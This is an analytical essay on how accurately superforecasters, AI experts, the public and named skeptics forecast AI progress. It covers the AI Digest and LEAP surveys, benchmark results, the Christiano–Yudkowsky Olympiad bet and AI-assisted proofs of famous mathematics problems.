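The evidence is even weaker for AI, because the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about other topics, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and skill at one may not carry over to another. On the four AI questions, the group that was more worried about AI was also more accurate. But superforecasters and experts differed in many other ways. For example, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The group averages cannot show whether the more worried people within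 each group were better at forecasting AI.

The short-run questions may also have been poorly suited to separating the two camps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong risk proponents gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. People who make similar short-run forecasts will get similar scores, however much they disagree about 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Another possibility is that the camps mostly agreed about the next few years of AI and disagreed about what would follow.

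The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has not been clear, a panel will judge what he would say. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If the answer is yes, their squared gaps will be 0.83 and 0.98, so the experts will score better, but both groups will have been badly wrong. If the answer is no, both gaps will be below 0.01.

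## Two forecasting panels of 2025 and 2026

Only four of the 2022 tournament's settled questions were about AI benchmarks, but two later panels were mostly about AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey around the end of 2024, and the deadlines for all of the survey's questions have passed. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, superforecasters, members of the public and experts from several fields answer the same questions. Many of LEAP's deadlines are still years away.

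### Who answered the AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024, when many people were asking whether AI development was about to stall, to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland reached the 421 respondents through AI Digest's newsletter, its Twitter account and their own contacts.

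Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reviewed the results with the organizers. About 73% of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

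Most respondents were therefore risk proponents who expected fast progress. Their dates were much earlier than 2047, the date AI researchers gave in 2023, partly because AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, while the researchers' survey also included physical work.

### Forecasts and results for 2025

The table gives the median forecast for each question. For OpenAI's risk levels, the forecast is the probability that the company would report a model at the higher level. "Annualized" revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

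| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
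| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| **OpenAI's risk levels** | | | |
| Cybersecurity rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises to high | Medium | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| **Wider effects** | | | |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
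| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The ratio of actual gain to forecast gain, which the AI Futures Project also used to assess its own scenario, was 1.0 for FrontierMath, 1.1 for RE-Bench, 1.4 for OSWorld, 1.7 for Cybench and 0.8 for SWE-bench Verified. AI improved faster than the median forecast on four of the five, though only slightly on two of them.

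The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The overall median of 40% was close to the actual score because it fell between the two. Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected the score to pass 50%, and admitted to reading too much into o3's jump.

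The survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Some respondents also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since those might attract scrutiny.

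The OSWorld result is harder to interpret. Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Forecasters had expected AI to close most of the gap with the students in a year, and it closed all of it. But the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so some of the gain could reflect easier tasks.

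The forecasts on the three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk levels have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without which the score would be 0.14. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and the organizers at first expected to void that question, but they later resolved it as yes. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard, because it could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

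Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. An old starting figure again explains part of the error, since the survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents, who were worried about AI themselves, also greatly overestimated how many Americans shared their concern.

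Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, 58% did. This suggests that respondents knew roughly how uncertain benchmark scores were but were overconfident about revenue, although the ranges are far from independent because everyone was forecasting the same few results. Epoch AI thinks respondents did worse on wider effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next edition, which again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

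### Early and late dates within the survey

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The mean was −0.014 for the early group and 0.059 for the late group. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

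But about four fifths of the late group expected HLMI in the 2030s, since half of all respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The comparison therefore can't show how accurate the forecasts of people who expect HLMI in 2080 would have been.

Expecting AGI late also doesn't require forecasting low benchmark scores. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about real progress toward AGI, so a year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement, even if both had forecast every score correctly.

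The organizers also asked how likely HLMI was to be extremely negative for humanity. Binksmith and colleagues said the answers would let them see whether people with high or low estimates forecast better. They plotted the forecasts by risk group, but Epoch AI's review compares accuracy only by when respondents expected HLMI. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 10% or less, which may be enough for a useful comparison.

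Some risk proponents did well. Ajeya Cotra, the AI risk researcher, came third. She had registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, according to Planned Obsolescence, a week before OpenAI announced o3. But three quarters of the sample saw a substantial risk, so worried people would probably take most of the top places even if risk views had nothing to do with accuracy.

### How LEAP works

LEAP is better suited to comparing fields, because its organizers chose the participants by profession. They are the same institute that ran the 2022 tournament. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, whom they selected partly because policymakers would be likely to consult them. *Introducing LEAP* gives the membership:

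| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy | 119 | From think tanks and research groups such as RAND and Brookings |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The same kind of forecasters as in the 2022 tournament |
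| Public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants from earlier studies, with answers weighted to match the US population |

Panelists receive a new set of questions each month for three years. When the answer is a quantity, they usually estimate the values it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that generative AI will assist in less than 9% of US work hours in 2030, and a 50% chance that it will assist in less than 18%. Panelists also explain their reasoning, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

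The organizers repeat some questions. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, they asked panelists where AI's impact would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

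### Small differences between disciplines

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. The organizers compared every pair of these groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. *Introducing LEAP* calls this similar to what chance would produce, and concludes that the data don't support the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress while industry staff expect more.

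The 32 significant results are somewhat more than the 20 or so that chance alone should produce at the organizers' 5% threshold. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered every question and each group appears in three of the six pairs. If they were independent, the excess would be hard to attribute to luck. Small differences between the fields may exist.

The differences between fields are small compared with the disagreement within each field. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in expert forecasts comes from disagreement among experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The top quarter of experts predicted that at least 50% of new drug sales in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter predicted 10% or less.

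Only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading companies, so its forecasts may not reflect what people building the most advanced models expect. The chief executives of those companies predicted much faster progress than the panel did.

Experts differed more clearly from the public, who predicted less progress in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect slightly less progress where they disagreed.

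### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known early result did not mean what its organizers first reported. It came from a question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

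But the organizers had not asked for the chance of each scenario. They had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. In the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, a reader raised two objections:

- Choosing the closest of three descriptions is different from saying that it came true. A panelist might choose "rapid" when AI could do only some of the things on the list.
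- A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" answers 30%, and so does someone who is only slightly confident in that figure. In the same way, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.

The organizers accepted the criticism and changed the wording. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That is much harder to score or to compare with company leaders' predictions. An expert might answer 23% because they think rapid progress is unlikely, or because they expect AI to end up somewhere between the scenarios described and split the vote.

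In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

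### LEAP's first results and Todd's scoring

LEAP does not appear to have published a full comparison of its groups' accuracy, although its organizers plan to. The most detailed scoring so far is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. The table combines the results Todd reports with those in LEAP's updates.

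| Measure and deadline | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, 2026 | Experts 14%; Todd 23% | At least 33% by around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours; experts 3.4; superforecasters 3.5; Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
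| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecasts failed almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The test's makers keep changing the problems, so the two figures may come from different sets.

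A reader of that update pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant solving five. The four leading models had previously solved one each and three between them, so AI as a whole had gained two problems rather than four. That makes the jump less dramatic, but a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 still amounted to only about two solved problems.

The task-length forecasts date from spring 2026, when the best measured result was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a new figure of just over three hours. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the year and nearly reached the other two groups' medians. Todd's forecast of six hours still seemed on track in October.

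If Todd's figures for work refer to LEAP's question about work hours, as they seem to, they are weaker evidence of underestimation than they first appear. LEAP had told panelists that AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in November 2024. That figure came from an early draft of an economics paper, and Murphy and colleagues note that a later draft implied about 4.1%. A forecast of 4% was therefore double the number the panelists had been given. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the actual increase was only about 40%, and the panelists overestimated growth from a starting point that was too low. Some of the apparent forecasting error came from poor information about the present, as it did for Cybench and AI revenue in the earlier survey.

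Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. This ranking agrees with the results of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't hold for every measure. Superforecasters expected AI to handle slightly longer tasks by the end of 2026 than experts did. They also expected it to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. By that spring, superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's overall impact more than experts had.

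Todd was one of the forecasters being scored, and he chose which questions to discuss. Of the five formal forecasts he counted, three fell within his stated ranges. The other two, including his programming forecast, predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might also have been too high.

The timing of his review also favors his conclusion. When a question has a deadline at the end of 2026, a reviewer can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't tell that one was too high until the deadline. A review in October will therefore find some of the underestimates and miss some of the overestimates. But with just over two months left, the timing can't explain errors as large as the one on programming.

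Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow on a hard benchmark. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and a later doubling can take it from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects two more points each time will soon forecast too low.

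Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. Todd, who had expected the same, found none.

The two panels overlap on FrontierMath, where the AI Digest respondents were much more accurate. Their median of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd, who was more bullish than most LEAP panelists, expected only 32% a year later. The junior respondents had less standing than LEAP's professors. But they followed AI closely enough to read the newsletter or the researchers who shared the survey, and many answered just after o3's result. Recent knowledge of AI models may have helped them more than seniority would have.

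LEAP also surveyed its panelists about AI risks in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. For smaller disasters, defined as AI-driven events causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median chance was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Because the same people are forecasting AI's abilities and its risks, LEAP's organizers will eventually be able to check whether the more worried panelists were also more accurate on questions about AI alone.

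## Mathematics: the milestone almost everyone placed too late

In July 2025, AI models reached the gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest for high school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Superforecasters, AI researchers, AI safety researchers and mathematicians had forecast steps along the way, and most expected them to take years longer than they did.

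### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score on that year's problems. According to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had the same time limits as the contestants, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

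Participants in the 2022 tournament had estimated the probability of this event, as had the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made a public bet about it in February 2022. The tournament figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column gives each forecast's contribution to a Brier score.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
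| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four scored much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. Squared error also understates how far apart the forecasts were. Yudkowsky thought gold was seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, but his squared error was only about a quarter smaller.

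Some people gave higher odds. In the discussion below Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader said 30%, citing only intuition. Another found a new play-money prediction market on the question, where the trading price serves as a probability, at 58%. He thought this was obviously too high and bet it down to 40%. A new market can have very few traders, so its price is weak evidence of wider opinion, but 58% was closer to the outcome than any of the forecasts in the table.

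### A bet between two risk proponents

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as the sixth, or the third if the sixth was of a type that suits computers.

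They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, using the ratio between the probabilities the two men had given to what happened:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's. A reader called that far too large a change, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds much less. Each of them had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours, and what mattered was whose general picture of AI was right.

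Christiano saw the bet mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. If he lost because an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap to far more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Losing would also suggest that he was too confident about the future in general. But he thought it would reveal little about whether past trends are a good guide, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. It also wouldn't show whether progress is gradual in well-funded areas, because few people had invested in this one.

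Yudkowsky saw the Olympiad question as a substitute for a larger disagreement. He said he and Christiano settled on it only after he had listed several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was also willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, when it would be difficult to collect.

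Both men take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. They disagree about whether AI will visibly transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, or leap ahead with little warning. Yudkowsky's win is therefore slight evidence for his side of that dispute, but it isn't evidence that risk proponents forecast better than skeptics.

The original challenge had required the AI's code to be public before the contest, so the bet needed a rule for resolution. In July 2025, Christiano apparently posted a simpler rule in a comment on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems fully correctly. The market later resolved to yes, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed it.

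Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better, at least in 2025. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but that year it had only one, which the US team's coach rated "brutal", and AI failed to solve it. Epoch AI (2025) therefore saw the gold medal as incremental progress, mostly in reliability on problems of easy to medium difficulty. In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar, harder contest had argued to Christiano that gold was much easier for AI than the hardest problem, because in some years most of the other problems suit software.

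### FrontierMath and the shape of progress

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel what score AI would reach by 2030. The median expert said 75% and the median member of the public said 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more.

AI scored about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than three quarters of the experts had forecast a lower score than that for 2030, and AI passed their forecasts more than three years early. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was nearly right about how high the score would go, but expected it to take years longer.

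Part of the error comes from thinking in percentage points. Progress on a benchmark is often steadier in log-odds, which for a score p are:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 2% has −3.9, and 94% has 2.8. This scale can help when a benchmark has a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones, and most in between. If an AI system's ability improves at a constant rate, it solves the few easy problems first, then the many in the middle, then the few hardest. Its percentage score therefore rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, while its log-odds rise in roughly a straight line.

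Starting from 2%, six equal steps of 1 in log-odds give scores of 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89%. The first step adds 3 points and the fourth adds 24. Someone who saw only the first step and expected each later step to add 3 points would forecast a final score of 20% instead of 89%. Todd's method of counting in doublings is a good approximation for low scores, but log-odds also work for high scores such as 60%, which cannot double.

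FrontierMath only partly supports this. The original calculation below takes the score at the end of 2025 and extends the previous trend nine months, to September 2026. The result depends on whether the trend starts from the 2% record of November 2024 or from the roughly 25% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model a month later.

| Method | Trend from 2% | Trend from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points each month | 67% | 53% |
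| Same gain in log-odds each month | 89% | 55% |
| Actual score | 94% | 94% |

Extrapolating in log-odds from the earlier starting point comes within 5 points of the actual score, while extrapolating in percentage points misses by 27. Both methods fail badly from o3's score, because most of the gain since November 2024 had come in a single jump and progress was slow over the following year. Forecasters who thought in log-odds would have avoided assuming that a low score must stay low for years, but they could not have used log-odds to predict when the next jump would come.

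### Forecasts about famous open problems

Contest and benchmark problems have answers that someone already knows. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems whose answers nobody knew. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

AI helped to solve two more in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal system, that smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model.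 The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Rubinstein reported a separate check that found no errors.

The table shows what people expected for a Millennium problem. The researchers' forecast comes from the fourth round of Grace's survey, as reported by Todd. Metaculus (2024) refers to a question on the subject on the public forecasting site. The remaining figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* and from Murphy and colleagues.

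| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (17 forecasters) | From October 2024 | 26.5% before 2030; 50% by December 2035 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | Perhaps a year and a half away |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20.4% by 2030; 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | August–September 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
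| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2025 | 2% by 2027; 40% by 2030; 80% by 2040 |

The AI researchers expected a wait of about thirty years, but the actual wait was 21 months. Charles Platt had noticed the same thirty-year interval in forecasts of transformative AI. LEAP's experts disagreed widely even about 2040, with a quarter of them giving probabilities above 81% and another quarter giving probabilities below 30%.

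Hassabis came closest. His forecast in early 2025 of a year and a half pointed to the middle of 2026, and later press coverage suggested that he had Navier–Stokes in mind. But he was talking about his own company, and OpenAI got there first. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but Marcus was proved wrong within fifteen months.

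Even OpenAI did not foresee its own result. On 1 September it heard rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and it set its new model to work on all six that remained. Four days later, the agents had their solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

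### Solved in 2026, unresolved until 2028 or later

Forecasters could score well on LEAP's question despite being wrong about AI, because a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland noticed this and put his forecast for 2027 close to zero, partly, he explained, because it would help his Brier score.

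A proof that first appeared in September 2026 cannot satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027, so the question will resolve as no, and a 2% forecast will have a nearly perfect squared gap of 0.0004. If Todd's 7% was an answer to the same question, it will also score very well, even though he regrets it. The 2030 question is uncertain for the same reason. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

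This makes LEAP's 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. Mayland suspected that the fine print had lowered other panelists' forecasts, but he also thought some had never seen Hassabis's statement, which influenced his own forecast more than anything else. The figure is also close to what the human record alone would suggest. At a rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next five is 18% (1 − e^(−5/25)). Mayland thought even that rate was too high, since the problems were about a century old on average.

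The Metaculus question instead requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would probably fail the first condition, because he guided Claude through months of work (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). LEAP's question also covers AI that "substantially assists", if a panel of five specialists agrees the result would have been unlikely without it.

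A dispute over Navier–Stokes further complicates the question of independence. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of AI tools from both companies. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November. AI contributed substantially to both efforts, so the forecasts in the table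 were too late whoever deserves the credit.

### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians know best how hard these problems are, but few of them published forecasts with dates. The clearest record is from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who regularly tests AI models and is known for resisting hype.

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own, at a cost comparable to human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance. Less than a year later, he wrote that he expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). Besiroglu expected fast progress but had co-written a rebuttal of the case for likely extinction, so this bet, like the Olympiad bet, does not divide risk proponents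 from skeptics.

After the Olympiad result, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a passage that Willison reposted in July 2025. The proof came sixteen months later. Litt's answer was not strictly a failed prediction, because it was about what was clear at the time and he added that the remaining obstacles might fall soon. But a reader would still have expected a long wait.

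Litt's later reactions show how quickly the evidence changed. In a conversation with Epoch AI, he judged that the open problems AI had solved by then were only about as hard as low- or mid-level Olympiad problems. In a later test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from the mathematicians' own unreleased papers. OpenAI's model appeared to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said the models did better than he had expected, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

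OpenAI's October release surprised people who had already revised their views. Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' reactions. Xiaolei Wu found that AI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this to happen, "but maybe something like one year later". Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was resolved six weeks later. These mathematicians may misremember what they once expected, but they have little reason to exaggerate how wrong they were.

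### From known answers to new results

Many forecasters expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and discovering something new. Todd gives this as a reason for his 7%. Litt made the most specific argument for it, which was that Olympiad contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles to AI doing such research by itself, including long-term planning, consistency over long stretches, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

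People who expected a gap between winning math contests and solving famous problems were right, but they greatly overestimated how long it would last. The models that won gold in July 2025 did not immediately start solving famous problems, and Litt's assessment of AI's early results suggests that they were still working at contest level. But OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the Olympiad, and Navier–Stokes followed four months later.

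AI reached the milestone partly because a company could buy so much work at once. OpenAI's September effort ran for 88 hours and grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at a time. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, and the computing cost millions of dollars. Litt's comparison of hours with years assumed that years of work would take years of calendar time. Forecasters also had no past trend in spending to extend, a point Christiano made about theorem proving in 2022. Large spending had upset forecasts about Go in the same way.

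Computer-checked proofs also helped, mainly by verifying results that had already been found. OpenAI's agents had their solution before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. The translation let people trust the result without first understanding the proof, and understanding Alpöge's 17 million lines would have been almost impossible. Few other fields can check a discovery this easily, so a forecaster who expected progress in mathematics too late should be careful about shortening all their other timelines by the same proportion.

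The 2026 results also don't cover everything that mathematicians mean by new work. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are. People had already posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the problems on OpenAI's October list.

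## Named skeptics of AI progress

Most of the mathematicians whom AI surprised had published few forecasts, so one error is weak evidence about their overall judgment. Some prominent skeptics have longer records. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both publish dated predictions and grade them every year. Other skeptics made a single claim specific enough to test. Everyone in the table expected slow progress or firm limits, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

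| Person | Field | What the main claim concerns | View of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | Earliest dates for cars and robots | Little danger for centuries |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | Flaws of present systems; limits of making them larger | Rejects extinction by 2030; fears misuse and concentrated power |
| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller | Linguistics | What training on text can never achieve | Bender dismisses extinction and stresses present harms |
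| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | What training on text can never achieve | Not worried about extinction |
| Bryan Caplan | Economics | A deadline for passing exams | Has bet against AI ending the world by 2030 |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive science | Flaws of present systems | Unworried for decades; frightened since 2023 |

### Brooks on cars and robots

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He mostly listed events that would not happen before a given date, along with a few that would happen by one, and gave no probabilities. He also guessed that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made up the figure. In a 2014 essay, he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

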